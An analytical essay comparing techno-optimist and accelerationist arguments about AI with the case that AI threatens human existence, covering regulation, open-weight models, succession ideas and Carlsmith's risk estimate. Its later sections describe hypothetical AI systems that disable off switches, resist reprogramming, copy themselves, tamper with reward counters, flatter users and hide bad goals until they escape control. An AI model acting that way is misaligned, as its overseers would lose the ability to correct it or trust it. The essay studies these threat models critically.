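In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He thinks markets should decide which technologies people develop, because central planners can never know enough.

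Andreessen draws on the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that a market is "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) uses tin as an example. If a mine closes, or somebody discovers a new use for tin, the price goes up. Manufacturers all over the world then use less of it, although hardly any of them know what happened. A planner who wanted the same result would have to collect facts from thousands of people, many of whom could not put what they know into words, and the facts would be out of date by the time they arrived.

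In Andreessen's version of Land's techno-capital machine, new technology lowers prices, so buyers have money left for other things, which gives entrepreneurs a reason to invent more. The best ideas win and combine into better ones. As evidence that everyone gains, he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Andreessen writes that the machine "serves us", but Land drew a much darker conclusion from a similar picture. In 1994 he wrote, without meaning it as a complaint, that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

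He doesn't explain why Land was wrong. His best answer would be that companies earn money by giving customers what they want, and the customers are people. That has been true so far, but if AI systems came to run the companies and control most of the spending, the companies would compete to serve those systems instead. Nordhaus's figure doesn't settle this, because it measures how people shared the gains from past inventions, not whether the next invention will do more good than harm.

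Hayek's argument is strong against a ministry that wants to choose which AI products people may have, but much weaker against a general rule about dangerous ones. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that a state could ban certain poisons or require precautions in their use without harming competition, and he recognised that prices fail to account for harms like factory smoke. An AI company that took a small chance of killing everyone would likewise impose nearly all of the risk on outsiders. Market prices would not reflect that risk, because no one would survive to make the company pay damages.

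Verdon and bayeslord also argue that regulation makes companies more alike and so slows the discovery of anything better. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose two strains of bacteria are equally common, and each cell leaves one descendant in the first strain and three in the second, for an average of two. The second strain then makes up three quarters of the next generation, which raises the average to two and a half. If every cell had left two descendants, the average would have stayed at two.

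The theorem is sound, but fitness in it means only the number of descendants. Verdon's own examples show why that isn't the same as improvement. Slot machines and TikTok, which he blames on the pursuit of pleasure, are also what competing companies found would sell. Variety is also dangerous when one trial can end all the others. On Manifold, Hsu suggested that people who fear AI would accept as much variety as possible if somebody could prevent the very worst outcomes. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because great inventions also come from the extremes. Sometimes they do, but people routinely make similar trades. Laboratories that study deadly viruses work behind sealed doors and still make discoveries. Verdon also compared AI to the stock market, where people who take calculated risks see their wealth compound, but compounding stops for an investor who loses everything.

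His position on control has softened since 2022. He now thinks some central direction is useful if it is simple. He argues that few commands should come from the top because little information reaches it, and his model is the single interest rate set by America's central bank. He still prefers no AI regulation until people understand the technology better. Yet a compute threshold, a level of computing power above which a rule applies, would be about as simple as an interest rate. It would not require a regulator to understand the whole economy, so any objection to it would have to rest on other grounds.

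### Machines as successors

Verdon and bayeslord do not share Andreessen's confidence that people will remain in control. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they disclaim any loyalty to biology and describe some of the movement, including Beff Jezos, as "post-humanists". They write that minds will have to move into other materials to reach the stars, and that people will one day find attachment to the human form as quaint as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

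The idea is older than e/acc. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that a person is the pattern of activity in the brain, not the flesh that carries it, so the person would survive if a surgeon replaced the brain piece by piece with circuits that did the same work. He thought culture had already replaced genes as the main thing people pass on, and that machines could carry it further than bodies can. In *Robot* (1999), he considered that robots might displace humanity altogether. This worried him less than it worried most people, because he regarded robots as humanity's children, and he thought people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

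Richard Sutton has made the most direct recent case. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for helping create reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, said that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority can decide on humanity's behalf to stop, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. He also said that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose whether to see those beings as their offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified.

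His four reasons concern what will happen. If they are correct, succession is hard to avoid, but that does not make it good, any more than the certainty of death makes death good. The moral argument comes from the comparison with children. Parents expect their children to outlive them and to want different things, but they also have long experience of how children turn out, and few would think it fair for children to hasten their parents' deaths.

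Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" when Musk argued at his own birthday party in California that AI might destroy humanity. Page meant that Musk favoured his own species as a racist favours his own race. Musk replied that he was in favour of humans. Max Tegmark, who was there, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural next step in the evolution of the cosmos. The story comes from Musk and other guests, who disagree on the year, and Page has never set out the argument in print.

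The accusation has some force. If a machine could suffer and hope as a person does, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon should count against it. But accepting that a new mind matters does not make it permissible to replace the minds that already exist. Most people believe it would be wrong to kill one person to make room for a happier one, and that belief does not depend on thinking the happier person inferior. Hsu raised a version of this objection with Verdon, describing people for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humans. Verdon said he understood, since evolution had given everyone a wish to preserve their own genes and ideas, but he asked them to step back and value all lifelike matter. Explaining where a preference came from does not refute it, since evolution also gave people their concern for strangers and perhaps their admiration for intelligence.

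A worthy successor would presumably have to be conscious. Otherwise the future might be what Bostrom calls a Disneyland with no children. Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because these would lose out in evolution to conscious ones. That is true only if consciousness does something useful that nothing else could do as efficiently, since an unconscious machine that did the same work with the same energy would be at no disadvantage. Verdon and bayeslord simply assume that consciousness appears when intelligence reaches a certain scale. Nobody knows whether today's AI systems experience anything, however good they are at mathematics, so success at difficult thinking is at best weak evidence of consciousness.

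Consciousness would not make a successor worthy either, since it could have feelings and still care nothing for knowledge, beauty or anyone's welfare. Moravec expected machines to inherit human culture because people would build them, and today's language models do learn from an enormous amount of human writing. That gives them knowledge of human values, but a system can know those values without sharing them. The *Notes* also reply that higher intelligence would never have evolved if earlier species had feared their own offshoots. But those species, most of them now extinct, had no choice in the matter, whereas people do for now. Since nobody could undo a succession, even someone who hopes for worthy heirs has a reason to find out first what they would be like.

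### Whether fear of AI fulfils itself

Verdon has more recently argued that predictions of doom help to bring it about. He uses the word *hyperstition*, from Land's circle at Warwick, for a belief that makes itself true. On Manifold he said that people steer the world towards whatever they expect, as drivers drift towards whatever they are looking at.

He described several ways this could happen. People who study catastrophes may create the means for them, as when research on dangerous viruses ends in a leak. Threats to unplug AI systems or bomb data centres might start a conflict with machines that had come to want to survive. And people who feared powerful AI described it so vividly that they persuaded others it was worth building. The last point fits the history of the AI companies, since fear of AI helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

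The other two are possible, but Verdon offered no evidence that they are likely, or that they outweigh what warnings prevent. Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Programmers spent years repairing old software because others had warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong. The effect of a warning depends on how people act on it. If frightened people founded companies that made the danger worse, their mistake could as easily have been founding the companies as being frightened.

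Verdon's advice to stop thinking about doom also fits poorly with his other beliefs. He told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, but later in the same conversation he said that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He said that today's AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival, but his general theory is that every system tries to persist, and he accepted that machines might come to want to survive. If they did, they could be dangerous whether or not anyone had predicted it.

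## The practical case against restricting AI

Someone can oppose restrictions on AI without any theory about the universe. Andreessen (2023) made such a case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, four months before his manifesto, based on economics, politics and the history of technology. He considered five fears about AI and rejected four: that it would kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, or make inequality much worse. He accepted the fifth, that it would help bad people do bad things, but thought criminal law and AI-assisted defences could deal with that.

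He answered the fear of extinction by writing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This dismisses the fear too quickly, because a chess program isn't alive either and still works steadily towards checkmate. But most of his case doesn't depend on this point. Someone who thinks AI is fairly dangerous could still believe that government restrictions would make things worse.

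### Who gains from rules

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government. He assumed that officials wrote expensive rules because they did not understand economics. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalls his surprise that many of them understood it well, and that some companies were afraid he would get rid of the costly rules. He explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol that day without competition. The regulators like them too because a law that closes everything is easy to administer.

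In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and kept out the rest. He thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want, with the Baptists as their cover.

A large AI company can have good reason to lobby for a rule that costs it money, because the rule may put smaller competitors out of business. Suppose a government requires a licence to train AI models, and the audits, lawyers and paperwork cost each company $10 million a year. A company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of them on the licence. A start-up with sales of $20 million would spend half, and would probably close. If ten such start-ups closed and all their customers moved to the large company, its sales would rise by $200 million, and it would need to keep only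 5% of that as profit to cover the licence.

Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to control banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), written for Andreessen's firm, makes the same argument and adds that more than a thousand small banks have closed since the law passed. But banks were consolidating before the law, which weakens the example. The number of American commercial banks fell by more than half between the mid-1980s and 2010, and the biggest banks bought several failing rivals during the financial crisis.

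The GDPR, Europe's 2018 privacy law, provides better evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors a week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

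Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. McCune objects that some versions would have applied to research laboratories and hobbyists. A threshold based on computing power also covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which is hard to explain if they expected it to protect them from competition.

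Yandle's model also doesn't show that any particular rule is bad. Bootleggers profit from Sunday closing whether or not it reduces drunkenness. Whether a licence is worth having depends on its effects on both competition and safety, but Andreessen estimates only the effect on competition, because he thinks the danger is imaginary.

### Concentrated power and open weights

Andreessen warns that a protected market would concentrate control over AI as well as raise prices. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything", so whoever decides what it may say or do will have enormous power. He compares this with social media, where nearly everyone agreed that platforms should remove some material, such as child pornography. Once the platforms had a system for removing it, he says, governments and pressure groups kept asking them to remove more. A government could apply such pressure more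 easily if it licensed only three or four AI companies.

Masnick and Bode (2026) report at Techdirt, a technology news site, that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to turn off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the National Security Agency was finding them useful. The government also made OpenAI limit the release of one of its models. Customers who had built their work on the two Anthropic models had no way to keep using them.

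They could have kept using an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Andreessen wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". In his plan, large companies and start-ups would also build as fast as they could, with no government protection for either, and free models would compete with both. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that broke Microsoft's hold on computing and now runs most of the world's cloud servers. It calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and complains that Anthropic reduced its best model's abilities when people used it to improve a competing model.

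The free alternatives are now nearly as good as the best closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a standard index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supports open models, but its estimate that they lag by about four months is close to that of the independent research group Epoch AI.

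In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released an open model that rivalled the leading American ones, and officials in Washington considered banning American companies from using Chinese models. Twenty-five companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, responded by signing Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against broad restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories by August and quotes their argument that being closed does not make a model safe, since people can still breach or misuse it. An association of start-ups called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Mozilla reports that the American government decided against a ban.

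The main objection is that nobody can recall an open model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer and correct a fault for every user at once. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, and those people can also remove the model's safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed that removing the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200.

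The comparison with Linux fails here. When a programmer finds a security hole in Linux, its users want the fix and install it. A terrorist with a model that can help design a virus will keep the old version. Lambert and Xu quote the programmers' saying that enough eyes will find every bug, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read a program. Outsiders can still run experiments on the weights, which has helped safety research a good deal.

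In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he wants mandatory safety tests for every model, open or closed, before release. Masnick (2026) replies that Anthropic would still ban whatever makes open models good. That is exaggerated, but the same tests would be harder to pass for capable open models than for closed ones. A company could pass with a dangerous closed model by monitoring its customers closely enough, but a developer could not offer that assurance for an equally capable open model. For the most capable models, a strict test might amount to a ban on open release.

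Spreading power makes people safer in some cases, as when many newspapers protect against tyranny better than one, but not in others, as when many people own smallpox. Andreessen replies that defenders would have AI too. This is fairly convincing for software, because a company can search its own code for holes before a criminal does. It is less convincing for disease, because an attacker chooses when to strike and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

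Open weights may also spread power less than their supporters hope. Anyone can download a large model, but running millions of copies takes data centres, so the owners of the most chips would still have the greatest advantage. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also worry about concentrated power but disagree about the remedy. They accuse accelerationists of "blind faith in markets" and argue that competition rewards speed and profit at the expense of safety. They would treat AI as a commons, which would need far more public control than Andreessen could accept.

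### The record of precaution

Nuclear power is the accelerationists' favourite example of caution that killed people. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that the decision not to build it on a large scale is perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. McCune says outdated regulations have made new reactors almost impossible to build.

The figures on nuclear safety support them. According to Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, even including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. After Fukushima, Germany began closing its reactors early and burned more coal instead. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra pollution was killing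 about 1,100 people a year.

So fear of a visible danger led a rich, careful country to choose a larger, less visible one. Advocates of restricting AI should take this seriously, because a delay to useful medical research would also kill people nobody could name. But regulation was only one reason the West stopped building reactors. American utilities were cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. A study led by Philip Eash-Gates at MIT found that costs also rose because construction workers were getting less done per hour.

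Nuclear power also became this safe under strict licensing. American regulators required a heavy containment building around each reactor, which Chernobyl did not fully have. The low death rate is therefore weak evidence of how safe unlicensed reactors would have been. It does suggest that the later rules added little safety for their cost, which is a good argument against excessive rules but not against having any. Even the strongest supporters of nuclear power do not want highly enriched uranium sold freely.

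Nuclear power and AI also differ in how bad an accident could be. Chernobyl was terrible, but other countries could study it and change their reactors. Engineers can now calculate the danger from decades of accidents and near-accidents, while nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people.

Andreessen argues more broadly that people have panicked about every important technology, including electric light, cars, radio and the internet. He relies on Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper alarms that now look silly. He concedes that many technologies have caused harm and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a technology's harms and, if so, where those people are in the archive.

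Many warnings about new technologies have been correct. In 1925 Alice Hamilton, a doctor who studied industrial poisons, warned against putting lead in petrol, and the United States did not ban it completely for road cars until 1996. For a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, which favours precaution, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four clearly were. The other 84 cannot all be counted as justified, because scientists were still arguing about many of them. But a collection of false alarms that leaves out correct warnings cannot show how often warnings are correct.

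A second bias is harder to remove, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived every technology so far, whether the danger was small or people were lucky. Historians can record warnings about lead because most people survived it. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, no one would be left to record it. Smaller disasters and narrow escapes are more informative, since people are still around to count them.

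### Learning from use

*Permissionless innovation* is the principle that people may try new things without asking first, unless someone shows that those things are dangerous. McCune wants it as the default for AI, with the burden of proof on the regulator. He also wants new rules to apply only to the use of AI, not to its development. Andreessen says he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that isn't already a crime, and that if someone finds one, the government should ban it.

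The argument partly extends Hayek's point about planners, because a regulator who acts before people use a product has to guess what will go wrong. In a 2024 comparison quoted by Masnick and Bode, Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, said that governments did not outlaw cars just because somebody might one day build one that went 500 miles an hour and could not be steered. He thought they should wait to regulate AI until something happened that needed regulation.

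Cars do show that trial and error can work. In 1921 about 24 Americans died for every 100 million miles driven, and the figure is now a little over one. Drivers, engineers and officials learned from crashes that have killed more than three million Americans. But much of the improvement came from rules about how companies make cars. Since the 1960s federal law has set safety standards for the design of every new car, and manufacturers may not sell cars that fail them. The history of cars therefore supports Horowitz's view that rules should follow evidence of harm, but not McCune's view that rules should not apply to development.

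Two of McCune's other examples also weaken his argument. He praises medical trials for letting companies experiment safely, but a drug company needs permission before it tests a new drug on people. He describes how conflicting rules held back early American aviation until Congress put one national authority in charge in 1938, and he blames part of the harm on the delay in creating it.

People can learn only from mistakes they survive. Suppose each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through 20 generations without one would be 0.99^20, or about 82%. Nineteen safe generations would look like strong evidence for continuing, but the first disaster would come too late to learn from. The 1% is only an illustration, and accelerationists believe the real figure is close to zero.

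Opponents of restriction can also reply that an existential disaster would probably come with warning, because weaker systems would cause smaller accidents first and people could respond to those. If so, waiting for evidence is reasonable, provided that governments do act on the small accidents and that dangerous systems misbehave before they are powerful enough to do serious harm. But a government that has promised to regulate only how AI is used would have little power to respond, because the fault might lie in how a company trained the system.

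### The speakers' money

Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, so they profit if governments leave those companies alone. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), they present themselves as defenders of start-ups and call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Masnick and Bode point out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, which is not a start-up. They also note that the two investors backed Donald Trump in 2024 partly because he promised to leave AI alone, then said nothing when his administration took models offline. Nvidia, which promoted the letter on open weights, would presumably sell more chips if more people ran their own models.

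Andreessen makes the same accusation against the other side, writing that people who earn salaries or receive grants for warning about AI are "probably" bootleggers. McCune says that large foundations and established companies fund many of the groups that want regulation. This is partly true. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, has funded much AI safety research and was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor, gives money to groups that want to restrict AI. Both men might gain from rules that hurt Anthropic's smaller rivals, but they would lose a great deal if governments stopped frontier development.

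Motives are a good reason to check claims that outsiders can't easily verify, such as a company's account of what a rule would cost it. But they don't settle who is right, as Andreessen accepted when he wrote that attacking motives was not enough.

Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned in September that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly. An oligopoly would presumably benefit his shares, so he deserves some extra credit for arguing against his own interest. But Lonsdale also co-founded Palantir, which signed the letter on open weights, so his interests are mixed.

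## The argument that AI threatens human existence

The argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which Andreessen dismissed, does not require AI to be alive, conscious or hostile. It requires a system that is extremely good at bringing about some result, and a result that leaves too little for people to live on. The usual version has five premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that plan towards goals and outperform people at the things that bring power, such as science, business and persuasion.
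2. A system can be extremely intelligent whatever its goals are, so intelligence alone will not make it kind.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
4. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, which may leave a system with goals that nobody intended.
5. Such a system could become too capable for people to correct, so a serious mistake might be permanent.

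A goal in this sense is a pattern of behaviour and does not require the system to feel anything. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which adjusts its plan to whatever the opponent does and keeps working towards checkmate. MIRI argues that long, complicated tasks demand the same persistence, because things go wrong and the system has to find another route. On this argument, companies will build systems with goals simply because customers want the work finished. AI Impacts, a research group that has set out the reasons for each premise, adds that training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it.

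In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked an audience to imagine a robot whose only goal was to win chess games. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicts that unless its designers had been very careful, a sufficiently capable robot of this kind would stop people from unplugging it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. He says it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The example illustrates how a harmless goal might lead to harm.

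### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the second premise the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A superintelligence could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach for eternity.

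A more intelligent chess robot would therefore play better chess. It might come to understand ethics better than any philosopher, and use that understanding to predict when its owner would object to its plans. But it would have no reason to give up chess, because doing so would not help it win games.

Many people feel that a truly intelligent being would see that this goal was pointless. Yudkowsky believed something similar in the 1990s. Bostrom replied with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. He did not insist that Hume was right. He argued that even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully grasped them would obey them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty grasps them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) notes that a program built for a variant of chess in which each player tries to lose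 does not start trying to win as it gets more intelligent.

Bostrom stated several limits to the thesis. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible and does not show how likely companies are to build a bad one. It removes one reason for feeling safe, but the case for alarm depends on the other premises.

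### Why power helps with almost any goal

Bostrom called the third premise the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

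The chess robot might interfere with its off switch because doing so would increase the number of games it can expect to win. Suppose it would win 1,000 games in the coming year if left on, and there is a 5% chance its owner will switch it off on the first day. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 950 wins. If it disables the switch, it can expect 1,000. The robot has no fear of death, but its only goal is to win games, so 50 extra wins are reason enough to disable the switch. It also has a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it to play draughts, since it would then win no chess games.

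Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the large AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, treats the thesis as an empirical claim that could be false. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during storms. This system does harm without trying to gain control. Carlsmith also hopes that training might teach a system never to consider plans that involve seizing control, but he calls this "a delicate dance" because the system would have to keep ignoring something it could see was useful.

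Most people are intelligent and do not try to take over the world, which seems to count against the thesis. Carlsmith replies that for most people the attempt would take a great deal of effort and probably fail. Hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system far more capable than people might be able to gain power almost that easily. The reply is persuasive about incentives, but people also hold back because they care about one another, and whether an AI system would do so depends on its goals.

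### What training leaves inside

Omohundro assumed that someone would write the robot's goal into its software, but today's developers do not write goals that way. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how training starts with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A computer adjusts each weight slightly to make good outputs more likely, and repeats this billions of times. The process selects for behaviour, and the developers cannot find out what the system is aiming at by reading the weights.

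MIRI separates two ways this can go wrong. One is a failure of *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing the right target for training. If developers reward the chess robot whenever an internal counter of wins goes up, it can earn the reward by changing the counter without playing. Similarly, if a company rewards a model for pleasing its users, the model can earn the reward by flattering them.

*Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the system to adopt the goal its developers chose. Suppose the developers reward the robot only for genuine wins. It might learn to value winning games, or to value the sight of an opponent's king trapped on a board. Both goals would produce the same behaviour in training, because every win ended with a trapped king. But once it had a factory, a robot that valued the sight of trapped kings could skip the games and fill warehouses with boards already set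 up in checkmate.

Carlsmith gives a simpler case from the researcher Evan Hubinger. A system learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. If someone then moves the arrow, the system may go to the arrow and ignore the exit, because nothing in training showed which of the two it was looking for. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, which left humans with a taste for sweetness, and they later invented sweeteners that contain no energy. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares summarised the lesson as "You don't get what you train for."

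The difficulty would remain even if the system understood perfectly what its developers meant. People understand that evolution "selected" them to have children, and many still use contraception. But the comparison is weaker in another respect, because developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead and try to correct mistakes. They can search for situations that expose a bad goal and then retrain the system. Carlsmith thinks this might work, and regards how often training goes wrong as an open question.

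### Why a first failure might be the last

Developers normally correct machines after they fail. The chess robot could make that difficult by improving its own software. It would have reason to do so because a better program would win more games from then on. Omohundro considered forbidding such changes, but he expected the robot to treat the ban as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another machine to do the forbidden work.

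Recursive self-improvement matters here mainly because AI could change faster than people can correct it. Suppose developers need three months to find and remove a bad goal from a robot. If a new generation appears once a year, they can fix each one before the next arrives. If one appears every month, each robot will be three generations out of date by the time they fix it. MIRI imagines an AI system that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, and so does about 200 years of human thinking every week. MIRI accepts that such a system would still have to wait for experiments, but expects it to find ways to need fewer of them.

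Tests might also make a dangerous system look safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once nobody can control it. A chess robot planning to win as many games as possible would let its owner switch it off in the laboratory, because it would be dismantled if it fought back. A harmless robot would also let its owner switch it off, so the test could not distinguish the two. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power. It concludes that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", when a system could take over, because no one would survive to learn from a failure.

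But Carlsmith expects some systems to act too early, perhaps by stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and he thinks people could contain many of these attempts. Governments might then ban the most dangerous systems, as they have banned human cloning. This would protect people only if developers removed the cause of the behavior instead of merely training the next system to hide it better. Competition is another obstacle, since a company that spends time and money on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

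### Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes this as the book's central claim. MIRI, whose president, Nate Soares, co-wrote the book, says its leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act forcefully.

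Yudkowsky and Soares reach such a high figure in two steps. First, they argue that training could produce an enormous range of goals, and that hardly any of them would keep people alive and well if a superintelligence pursued them to the limit. Second, they argue that people would lose any conflict with it. They call the outcome an "easy call" and the details a "hard call", as in a human's game against the chess engine Stockfish, where nobody can predict the engine's moves but everyone knows it will win. A superintelligence could destroy people without hating them, just as people cut down orangutans' forests for the land even though most wish orangutans well.

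This version of the argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI no smarter than a moderately gifted human genius might be enough, because it could make thousands of cooperating copies of itself and work without rest. According to *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, their earlier writing instead assumed a fairly sudden leap. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* finds less that is new, saying that roughly the first two thirds of their book repeat a story told online between 2005 and 2008.

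*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees with about half of the book and concludes that the book proves much less than it claims. That seems right. The book gives good reasons to think that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but a claim of near certainty also needs reasons to think that no training method will work, that no partial failure will alert people in time, and that no system will end up with goals people can live with.

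The comparison with Stockfish does not supply those reasons. People trust Stockfish to win because it has played an enormous number of games under fixed rules, but there is no similar record of conflicts between people and superintelligence. Greater intelligence does not always bring control, either. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

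### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones were true, so that he could multiply the probabilities.

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
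| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

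Written out, the sum is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result depends heavily on a few guesses. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, so a reader might raise the chance that developers can build such systems from 65% to 95%. If the same reader also thought alignment more difficult, and raised that figure from 40% to 70%, the answer would be:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.131

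The result is about 13%. A reader who was equally impressed by progress but gave only a 10% chance that alignment is that hard would get a little under 2%. So two people who agree about how powerful AI will become can still give estimates of the danger that differ sevenfold.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for every claim, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, worked through the six claims with his own figures in the Alignment Newsletter. He got 3%, then decided one of his inputs was too low and settled on about 4%.

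This version requires AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. It does not require an intelligence explosion, a single dominant system or a sudden attack, because many systems could gain power separately over several years. Carlsmith's fifth claim is still a large step. Damage of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people would have a strong motive to respond to it.

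Critics have argued that estimating a danger by multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes it look too small. People seldom give any uncertain claim more than about 80%, and six claims at 80% multiply to 26%. If the true figure for each were 95%, the total would be 74%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to the 95% confidence in avoiding disaster that a 5% estimate implies.

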